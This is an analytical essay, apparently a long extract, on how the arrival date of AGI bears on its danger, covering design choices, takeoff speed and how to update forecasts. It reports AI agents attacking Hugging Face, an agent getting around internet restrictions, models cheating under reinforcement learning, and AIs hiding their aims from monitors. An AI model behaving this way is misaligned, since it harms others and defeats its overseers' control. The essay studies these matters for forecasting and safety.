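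LeCun expects this design to be safer. His slide on what such systems need says they should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that developers of language models rely on fine-tuning, extra training that adjusts a model's behaviour. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objects that such training can cover only some of the endless questions people might ask, so the model may answer the rest with nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers, but safety training could have gaps for the same reason.

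LeCun's systems would have built-in guardrails that limit what they could do. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to the risk of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. At Brown he said that agents that act without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". He therefore seems to rank the two designs by risk in the opposite order from Byrnes, though he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely with either.

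LeCun has a commercial interest in this ranking as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing world models and promises that its systems will be "controllable and safe". Brown University reports that the company has raised over $1 billion. In his conversation with Manyika, he predicted that "we will still be their boss" even if AI becomes better than people at research, because people use these tools to help themselves. That is a reason to want control over AI, but it doesn't show that people would have it.

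Byrnes and LeCun describe rather similar machines, which learn how the world works, search for a plan and score it against an objective. LeCun treats the objective as the place to build in safety. Byrnes writes of the equivalent part of a brain-like AGI's code that "nobody knows what to put in that slot". One of his examples of what can go wrong is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Giving the program better foresight wouldn't have prevented this, because pausing did achieve the objective as written.

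Byrnes has the better argument about how dangerous the kind of machine LeCun proposes would be, because nobody has yet shown how to write a guardrail against harming people that a very capable planner couldn't satisfy in some unwanted way. Such a guardrail has to refer to whatever the machine has learned about people and harm. A defender of LeCun could point out that engineers can read and rewrite an explicit objective, which they can't do with a language model's goals, but they would still need to know how to write a safe one.

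Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters little which of these designs comes first, because their argument about training would apply to a brain-like learner at least as well as to a language model. If the two designs carried risks of 95% and 98%, the change of design in the example would move the overall risk by less than two points. Their warning would apply to any design except one that engineers understood far better than today's.

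Byrnes is a little more hopeful than Yudkowsky, who compares training with evolution. Byrnes says this comparison involves two steps, because evolution shaped people's drives and the drives then shaped their behaviour. Byrnes expects AGI's programmers to write the drives themselves, and thinks this probably helps because one fewer step can go wrong.

The date AGI arrives is evidence about its danger only for people who are unsure which method will produce it. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Someone certain of this would expect the same design at every date, so a late arrival would not be evidence about the danger. The same is true of someone certain that language models will fail.

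Early AGI might not come from language models. Byrnes doesn't rule out superintelligence by 2030. Digital Watch reports that LeCun was optimistic about reaching human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, probably with a different design. At Brown, however, he said that after five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Language models could also help researchers find a different method sooner. Byrnes expects them to be no more than a useful tool in that search, but if he is wrong, the 90% share assigned to language models in worlds where AGI arrives early is too high.

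### What makes language models safer, and for how long

Byrnes accepts that language models have mostly behaved decently, and attributes this to the human text they learn from. He illustrates the text's importance with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof in difficult mathematics. Before any training, the chance is 1 in 10^50. It rises to 0.1% after the model learns from human text, to 1% after people rate its answers, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. On a logarithmic scale, human text accounts for about 95% of the increase. But reinforcement learning turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one, so a stage that looks small on this scale can still greatly change a model's behaviour.

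Byrnes thinks a model trained only on human text is sometimes incoherent or bad-tempered but often nice, and that most of this niceness is sincere, because people who write nicely are seldom plotting anything. Training on human ratings then removes most of the bad temper, but not the niceness that would end as soon as betrayal became advantageous, because raters can't tell it from the sincere kind. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects this to make treacherous niceness more common. Companies can fix the tests that reward cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid the problem altogether. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it, because the investigators did not examine the agents' training.

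Byrnes thinks that if language models reach AGI, it will be because companies rely much more on reinforcement learning and let the models keep learning after release. These changes would remove the features that make present models fairly safe. In the first example, the risk from language models would rise from 20% towards 40%, and AGI's arrival date would become less informative about the risk.

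Byrnes also expects that an AGI made from language models would go on to invent the more dangerous design. If it always did, and the new design still had a 40% risk, the total risk of the language-model route would be 52%, which is the original 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%. Early AGI would then be more dangerous than late AGI, with a risk of about 51% compared with 44%. He allows for an exception if the first AGIs were much wiser and better at cooperating than people, but he doesn't expect them to be.

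*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models are not secretly scheming, but takes this as evidence that they fall short of AGI, not that AGI would be safe. This position is coherent but hard to test before AGI exists, because any well-behaved model can count as one that falls short. Byrnes's view is easier to test, since it implies that models should cheat and deceive more as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training.

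Another safety advantage of language models is that people can read much of their reasoning, as the Hugging Face investigators did. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model, and if companies keep using models that reason in words. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor, so the advantage may already be shrinking.

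LeCun's design would lack this advantage from the start. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that a machine should search for solutions in an abstract mathematical space rather than in language. Engineers would need new tools to interpret that search, or would have to trust the guardrails.

Developers also usually finish training a language model before releasing it, so their tests apply to the model people will use. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning as it works, so an AGI that passed every test in March might have new knowledge, new options and different aims by June. Language models could lose this advantage if companies found a good way to let them keep learning after release.

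### How much safety research would carry over

If AGI comes from a new design, some of the safety work on language models will have been wasted. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, expects much less waste than Byrnes does. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he discussed MuZero, a 2019 reinforcement-learning system that Byrnes considers closer to brain-like AGI than language models. Greenblatt agreed that the two kinds of system can differ greatly in ways that matter for alignment, but he expected many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work on both, including training on people's ratings, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if its aims are bad).

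Byrnes doubts that training on ratings would work for a brain-like AGI. With a language model, the ratings only have to favour the better parts of what it can already do, and developers stop it from changing too much. If they train it harder on the ratings, it finds strange ways to score well and may just repeat the word "bean". A brain-like AGI would have no stock of human behaviour to choose from, so rewards would have to build all its behaviour. Byrnes expects a learner powerful enough for that to find much worse ways to score well, and in particular to learn not to get caught.

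He makes a similar objection to having a weaker, trusted AI check a small sample of a stronger one's decisions. If the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company, each decision depends on everything it has learned. The checker could hardly judge one decision without redoing the whole project.

Greenblatt thinks the break between designs may be less sharp. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggested that developers would first combine a weak version of the new design with language models and add a lot of human data to get results sooner. Byrnes replied that a person who automatically repeated what others said would learn less. Greenblatt answered that language models get more than repetition from human data, since training on random code makes them better in many other contexts.

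Greenblatt is probably right that companies would try to use the human data. But that data would make a mixed system safer only if it shaped the system's goals as well as its knowledge, and neither man has evidence about that. Greenblatt also doesn't put the chance of brain-like AGI above 50%, even if something very different replaces language models. The 40% risk in the example therefore has to cover many possible designs, including some nobody has thought of.

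The shift from game-playing systems to language models gives some evidence about what carries over between AI designs. Before chatbots, researchers had collected many cases of programs exploiting loopholes, like the Tetris program. Byrnes recalls that worrying about such loopholes became almost a joke once chatbots began to follow instructions sensibly. Companies then started training models on tasks whose results could be checked, and some early versions succeeded by lying and cheating. The researchers' description of the problem still applied to a very different design, though they had no complete solution.

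Researchers could test transfer more directly. One team could train a small planning system without human text and secretly give it an unwanted aim, and another could try to find the aim with tools developed for language models. Researchers could also track whether ratings, monitoring and spot checks become less effective as language models depend more on reinforcement learning. The results would support Greenblatt's view if the methods kept working and Byrnes's if they failed. Success with a small system would still be limited evidence about AGI, because such a system might be unable to hide its aim.

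Twenty more years of research on language models would do little to make a different kind of AGI safe if little of it carries over. Byrnes thinks superintelligence would follow within about two years of the new design's first impressive results, so he wants people to prepare while that design still looks irrelevant. Researchers can already study the brain, as Byrnes does. That would be good preparation for brain-like AGI, but much of his work might not carry over either if AGI came from a design quite unlike the brain.

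## How fast AI improves after AGI

Byrnes says that superintelligence would follow within about two years of a new design's first impressive results. This is a claim about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI, or its effect on the world, grows once it reaches a stated level such as AGI. Such a claim doesn't include a calendar date. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 or in 2070 and, in either case, think that superintelligence would follow within a week or after fifty years. But people easily mistake takeoff speed for an arrival date, because they state both in years and because some assumptions that imply earlier AGI also imply faster takeoff.

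### Three measures of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from AGI to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts lists his three categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from human level to superintelligence in under a year, which is moderate on this scale, though most people who now debate takeoff speed would call it fast.

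Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by world economic output instead. He calls it slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. People would almost certainly notice growth that fast, so a slow takeoff would give the world an obvious warning before growth became much faster.

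*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that an economy can fail this test even if AI grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI accounts for 0.05% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then grows by 3% in the first year, 7% in the second and 43% in the third, and almost quadruples in the fourth. The takeoff counts as fast because output doesn't double over four years before it first doubles in one.

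In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra measures progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, robotics, materials and spacecraft. She supposes AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, would happen in each calendar year. If the answer is ten, one year would bring as much new technology as people would otherwise have produced in a decade.

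Cotra prefers this to Bostrom's measure because "AGI" and "superintelligence" have no fixed meaning. If someone applies the term AGI to a fairly weak system in 2026 and expects superintelligence in 2033, their takeoff lasts seven years. If they reserve it for a stronger system that they expect in 2031, their takeoff lasts two years, even though they expect the same machines in the same years. Cotra suspects that many people with the earliest dates for AGI have a weaker machine in mind, which makes their takeoffs look longer than they are.

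### Why speed changes the danger

The danger argument assumes that people fail to correct a misaligned AI in time, and a slower takeoff gives them more attempts. Suppose developers need six months to look for a dangerous flaw and try to fix it, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 36% in a one-year takeoff, which allows two attempts, and 99% in a ten-year takeoff, which allows twenty.

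Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, relies on a similar idea in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that even in the scenario's better ending, the company gains only a few months and has little time to test whether its safety improvements work. He thought slow takeoffs were plausible but less pressing, because "we can do stuff about them later".

Twenty attempts are much less useful if the AI can hide its flaw, because they may all fail for the same reason. In an online discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). It would behave well to avoid getting caught, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would misbehave. He also doubted that visible trouble would make people respond sensibly. He said that during the Covid pandemic,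 governments were alarmed but American drug regulators still worked slowly.

Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. At the old pace of progress, a country six months ahead has technology that is six months better. If each calendar year brings ten years of progress, the same lead puts it five years ahead, and if each brings a thousand, 500 years ahead. Cotra thinks a country with weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's could probably impose its will on them. Sacks's balance of power therefore needs more than a close race, because at a thousand years of progress per year, even a three-day lead would amount to about eight years of technology.

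### Early AGI and slow change

Cotra uses takeoff speed to explain why people who now give similar dates for AGI still disagree so much about risk. A decade ago, she writes, people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in 20 years. Today even people who are fairly sceptical of the danger may expect AGI within five or ten years. She thinks the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but don't expect AI to transform the world until much later.

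She describes three views of what would follow if AI automated all the intellectual work of science in 2028. On the fast view, AI improves its own software and far exceeds human ability within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, but afterwards the AI takes only months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and building data centres before the feedback becomes strong. People would see physical changes earlier, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. The sceptics she has in mind expect no takeoff. They think AI might make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

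Some of the evidence fits her explanation well. In the 2023 forecasting study, for example, the sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their estimates of when it would displace humans differed by four centuries. Other disagreements fit it less well. LeCun thinks people would stay in charge of AI that was better than they are at research, and someone who believes that could welcome a very fast takeoff.

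Two people may disagree about AI danger because they expect AI to advance technology at different speeds. To test this, we could ask the less worried one to imagine that AI produced a century's worth of new technology between 2029 and 2031. If the thought alarms them, speed explains the disagreement, as Cotra claims. If it doesn't, the two disagree about what advanced AI would do.

Cotra was also explaining why people disagree about imminent risk. A slow takeoff lowers the risk by a given date, as a later arrival of AGI would, but it lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time well or if slow change keeps any one company or country from gaining an overwhelming lead.

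### Slow adoption as a safeguard

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: the invention of methods such as language models, the innovation that turns them into products, and the diffusion of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A hospital, for instance, has to establish that a tool is safe, satisfy regulators and reorganise its work before the tool makes much difference.

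Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits apply most strongly where mistakes can do serious harm. They surveyed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One widely sold tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and learning, because companies could not safely test unreliable cars at scale.

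In their view, both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so their argument would still apply if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. On this view, the danger depends much less on when AGI arrives than on how quickly and carefully people put it to use. A disappointing model is therefore no reason to agree with them. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that it was strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5's release, and that readers won over by disappointment with the model might not have understood the thesis.

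The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. It also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn, since teenagers learn in a few months. These examples are weaker than they look, because doctors can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without changing how their hospital works, and teenagers start driving lessons with at least 15 years' experience of seeing and moving around. Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed the kind of use in the doctor example with a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

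The reply is stronger on who has to adopt AI for it to become dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they could automate their own research while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt it. The resulting superintelligence could then help overcome delays elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that automation will continue to take on a gradually larger share of AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no such moment, but it forecasts a continuous rise that is very steep.

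Slow adoption now doesn't show which side is right, because some people who expect a fast takeoff also expect slow adoption before it. Yudkowsky told Christiano that world output would probably stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if the remaining delay is bureaucratic. If growth is still ordinary in 2028, neither he nor Narayanan would have to change his mind.

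In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified that slow adoption supports their argument about jobs, but not their argument about deliberate misuse. An attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt anything, so the misuse argument depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in defences, such as finding flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

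A misaligned AI can also cause harm before it is widely adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, when no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption could not have prevented that harm.

### How slow takeoff can be both earlier and later

Christiano and Cotra make claims about slow takeoff that can both be true, because they concern the timing of different events. Christiano writes that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world "sooner". Cotra writes in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect AI to automate science later. Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the difference.

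| Event | Fast-takeoff world | Slow-takeoff world |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly speeds up world economic growth | 2033 | 2030 |
| AI can do all the intellectual work of science | 2032 | 2036 |
| Superintelligence | 2033 | 2041 |

In the slow world, AI that still can't do everything is useful enough to change the economy by 2030. In the fast world, weaker systems make little difference, so economic growth barely changes until shortly before superintelligence. Large effects therefore come three years sooner in the slow world, as Christiano says, while full automation of science comes four years later, as Cotra says. In a footnote, Cotra allows for Christiano's point by adding that a slower takeoff leaves room for more acceleration before full automation.

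Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's "sooner" was misleading. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later date than he does, and sooner only relative to superintelligence. The dates in the table can be shifted to show this. If every event in the slow world came five years later, AI would begin to speed up growth in 2035, two years later than in the fast world but still eleven years before superintelligence.

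Having those eleven years matters more for safety than whether they begin in 2030 or 2035. During them, people would live with AI that was obviously changing the world but could not yet overpower them. In the fast world, they would have at most a year between automated science and superintelligence, and before that perhaps no economic sign that anything unusual was coming.

### One set of assumptions, two forecasts

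Cotra remarks that slow takeoff and late automation go together. This is because AI starts to help with AI research before it can do all of it. If that help is weak, AGI will arrive later and progress after it will also be slower.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculates this in three stages. It first predicts when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. To do this, it extrapolates the length of programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, and adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and staff and for the help AI already gives. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model calculates how long it takes to reach superintelligence. This takes a few months in some simulations,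 but in others the feedback from AI improving AI dies out, and only more computing power brings superintelligence.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how changing an assumption affects both when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves. Suppose that, at an unaided human pace, it would take six more years of work to build AI that can automate coding, and another six to get from there to superintelligence. Suppose also that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast in the first period and six times as fast in the second.

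| Assumption | Time until automated coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 years | 12 months |
| AI adds only half as much speed | 4.8 years | 21 months |
| Coding needs nine years of human-pace work | 6 years | 12 months |

A later date for coding automation is a reason to expect a slower takeoff only if the delay happens because AI helps research less. If AI is half as helpful to research as expected, coding automation comes later and takeoff slows down. If coding is harder to automate than people thought, automation is delayed by two years but takeoff is just as fast.

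In the full model, earlier arrival also goes with faster improvement. Its forecasters compare how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes with how long the previous one took. Under the median assumptions of *AI 2027*, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, ten would take about 19 months. Under the new model's median assumptions, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so ten would take 13 years. More computing power and better coding would shorten this. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027.

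This correlation arises partly because the same assumptions govern how much automation helps before and after AI takes over coding. The forecasters also assumed from the start that if AI improves quickly at coding, it will tend to improve quickly at research taste, so the correlation is not an independent finding about AI. The assumption about research taste seems reasonable, but Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how fast AI gains it, which he considers the most important number for a fast takeoff.

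The AI Futures Project revised the model in 2026. The model now also estimates arrival dates from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI already speeds up their programmers, which connects date and speed more directly. It also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before an improvement can have any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten.

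If early AGI tends to come with a fast takeoff, then early AGI is more dangerous, and the conditional risk, r(t), falls the later AGI arrives. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early AGI does tend to come with a fast takeoff. Writing about the model in December 2025, he said part of him expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because a vast amount of computing power would have accumulated by then.

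### Hardware overhang

Kokotajlo was describing a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap computing power that lets AI advance abruptly once someone finds the missing method. Suppose that in 2027 the world has enough AI chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, but nobody knows how to build one. If the stock of computing power doubles every year and someone finds the method in 2037, there will be enough to run about ten million copies at once. If someone had found it in 2027, the number of AI researchers would have started at 10,000 and could have grown only as fast as factories made chips.

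OpenAI used this idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement Altman published in February 2023. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. An early AGI would have less spare computing power to exploit, so it would probably improve more slowly, giving people more time to work out how to make it safe and adapt to it.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case in more detail. It argues that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, when better chips or a sudden rise in investment could make computing power jump. A ban on large training runs could enlarge the overhang, because companies could keep acquiring chips they weren't allowed to use. Today's leading companies may also be unusually cautious, and outsiders can see who is developing AI while it needs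 so much computing power.

The argument is less persuasive because AI companies' success encouraged investors to pay for more computing power, so its growth depended on what the companies did. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power has grown faster than an influential model of takeoff assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reported that Tom Davidson, who created the model, had predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His original settings gave AGI in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

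OpenAI advised reaching AGI early, before a stock of chips had built up. Rapid progress in AI since 2023 has helped to create that stock, so the reason for the advice no longer applies, at least if reaching AGI early depends on building data centres as fast as possible.

But a large stock of chips is not necessarily an overhang. If companies need all of them to train and run language models, and those models improve gradually as companies add more, the stock won't cause a sudden jump in capability. A jump would come from a method that used the same chips far more efficiently. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do this, so he thinks there is already an enormous overhang. Someone who expects language models to lead to AGI would see a much smaller one, though AI that got better at designing algorithms might find a more efficient method itself.

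The size of the overhang also depends on why AGI is late. Ten years of full-speed chip production before a breakthrough would leave much more spare computing power than ten years in which governments limited both chips and training. This is why, under Plan A, countries would destroy new data centres if their agreement collapsed. Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow considerably in the 2030s in any case. If he is right, a delay from 2035 to 2045 would add less to the overhang than present growth rates suggest.

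### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Fast takeoffs usually rely on AI helping to make better AI, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that this feedback loop needn't lead to runaway growth. Chips, energy, data, the time experiments take, human decisions and diminishing returns can slow it. For example, if coding takes up 40% of the work in a research project and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

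Estimates of how much AI speeds up even coding vary widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speedup of about four times. A METR study found a gain of only 4% to 20%, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Employees of an AI company may well overestimate AI's benefits, so the true figure is probably between these estimates.

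*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the strength of the whole loop using elasticities, which give the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. As a simplified example, suppose a 1% improvement in AI improves research enough to produce a further 0.4% improvement. A 10% improvement would then lead to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, with the shrinking gains adding up to about 17% in total. If the further improvement were 1.1% instead, each round would be larger than the last.

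Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves but seem to be getting stronger. This is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining takeoff has already begun, but it gives little reason for confidence that none will begin, especially since they describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. They add that AI might improve at the tasks in AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. Such a takeoff could look dramatic inside an AI company but still fall well short of superintelligence.

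In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another model from September, AI progress becomes self-sustaining when its feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. The speed of progress alone can't show whether this has happened. Progress may be fast because research is productive for other reasons, and a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees an acceleration. It can also stop being self-sustaining if research gets harder.

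The same model bears on Sacks's argument that close competition between companies showed there had been no rapid takeoff. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry can enter a self-sustaining acceleration even when no single company could alone. The companies' AI models might then keep scoring about equally well on benchmarks while all improving faster and faster.

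## What a missed date shows about danger

Suppose someone predicts that AGI will arrive by 2030 and destroy humanity, and 2030 ends without AGI. The prediction as a whole was wrong because AGI did not arrive in time, but this does not show whether AGI would destroy humanity if it arrived later.

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists derive a prediction from a whole group of assumptions, including some about their instruments. When the prediction fails, they learn that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the planets they knew about. They kept the law, looked for another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, so some astronomers looked for a planet they called Vulcan.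 But Vulcan didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's law, which Einstein's theory replaced.

People who say that only the date was wrong are keeping their claim about danger and revising another assumption, as astronomers did when the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match Newtonian predictions. This is logically consistent, but it worked for Uranus and failed for Mercury. Whether it is reasonable for AGI depends on how closely the claims about danger and timing are connected.

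### How far the danger estimate should move

S is the claim that AGI arrives by some stated year, and D is the claim that its arrival, whenever it comes, would be catastrophic. A forecaster gives S a 50% chance. She puts D at 40% if AGI arrives by that year and at 30% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate for D is 35%. The year then passes without AGI. The table shows how her estimates change, and how they would have changed if she had thought late AGI more dangerous than early AGI.

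| Her view beforehand | Claim | Before | After the year passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI is more dangerous (40% against 30%) | D and S | 20% | 0% |
| | D | 35% | 30% |
| Late AGI is more dangerous (30% against 40%) | D and S | 15% | 0% |
| | D | 35% | 40% |

Her probability for the combined claim, the one that makes headlines, falls to zero on both views. Her estimate of the danger changes by only five points, and on one of the two views it rises.

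The general rule is short:

change in P(D) = P(S) × [P(D | not S) − P(D | S)]

Before the deadline, P(D) is the average of P(D | S) and P(D | not S), weighted by the chances of early and late arrival. Once the deadline has been missed, P(D) equals P(D | not S). Subtracting the old P(D) from the new one gives the rule. In the first case, the change is 0.5 × (30% − 40%), or minus five percentage points.

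If danger and date are independent, the bracketed term is zero and a missed date does not change the estimate of D. The other factor, P(S), measures how surprising the miss is. If the forecaster had given the date only a 10% chance, her estimate of D would fall by one percentage point instead of five.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 will soon provide a real example. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast precisely enough for events to prove it right or wrong, and argues that it will probably fail. Anyone who agreed should hardly change their mind about the danger when it does. Someone who was nearly certain of the date has much more to learn. (They may also have to trust their own judgement less, including their judgement about danger.)

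The rule also works in the other direction. In the first case, if AGI had arrived on time, D would have risen from 35% to 40%. So people who felt safer after GPT-5, because AGI then looked further off, should feel less safe when progress is faster than they expected. Recently, faster progress has been the more common surprise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly off.

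A missed date can even raise the forecaster's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe in the next few years. Suppose she gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% from 2031 to 2040, and 20% later or never. If 2030 passes and she learns nothing else, her figure for 2031 to 2040 doubles to 60%, because the outcomes still possible had a combined probability of only 50%. With D at 30% for late AGI, her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe in those ten years rises from 9% to 18%, although she now thinks AGI is a little less dangerous. In practice she would probably also learn something else, such as that current methods are weaker than she thought, and would move some of that 60% past 2040.

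### Why AGI was late

The forecaster's 30% for late AGI is itself an average over the reasons AGI might be late. It might be harder to build than she thought, it might need a different method, or people might have slowed down. With some more invented numbers, her view beforehand could look like this:

| Reason AGI misses the date | Chance of this | D if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods work but need longer | 25% | 28% |
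| AGI needs a different method | 15% | 40% |
| People slowed down | 10% | 20% |

These chances add up to the 50% chance of a miss, and the weighted average of D is 30%. If she learns only that the date has passed, her estimate falls from 35% to 30%. But if she also learns that language models have stalled and that AGI will need a different design, her estimate rises from 35% to 40%.

She enters 40% there because she agrees with Byrnes about what will follow language models. Someone who agreed with LeCun would enter a much lower figure and find the same stall reassuring. A missed date would therefore support the doubt about language models that Byrnes and LeCun share, but it won't settle their disagreement.

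If today's methods can produce advanced AI but take longer than expected, safety researchers get more years to work with systems that resemble it. This is the most hopeful kind of technical delay, provided researchers use the extra time.

A deliberate slowdown, by contrast, reveals very little about how hard AGI is to build. The forecaster gives it the lowest figure because she thinks companies and governments willing to slow down are probably careful in other ways too. A higher figure might also be reasonable, because companies tend to slow down when something has frightened them, and whatever frightened them is evidence that the systems are hard to control.

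### The slowdowns of 2026

The most detailed evidence about deliberate slowdowns comes from OpenAI. On 18 August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

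At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress across the whole industry and said people must use the time they gain wisely. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he declined to give a probability of catastrophe because a single figure makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He thought the chance was very low if people make the right choices and much higher if they don't.

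The arrival date can affect the danger through preparation, method and takeoff speed. Belief in the danger can also affect the date, because people who think AI is dangerous can delay its arrival. A warning can therefore help make its own predicted date wrong. If a geologist predicts that a slope will collapse by spring and the town drains it, the slope may still be standing in June, but that wouldn't show it had been safe.

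However, the delays have been short so far. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models, so the company released a successor not long after it shelved GPT-6.1. A two-week pause can explain why a forecast is off by two weeks, but not why it is off by two years.

Forecasters also need to say whether their forecasts allow for slowdowns. In its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group decided that its future forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

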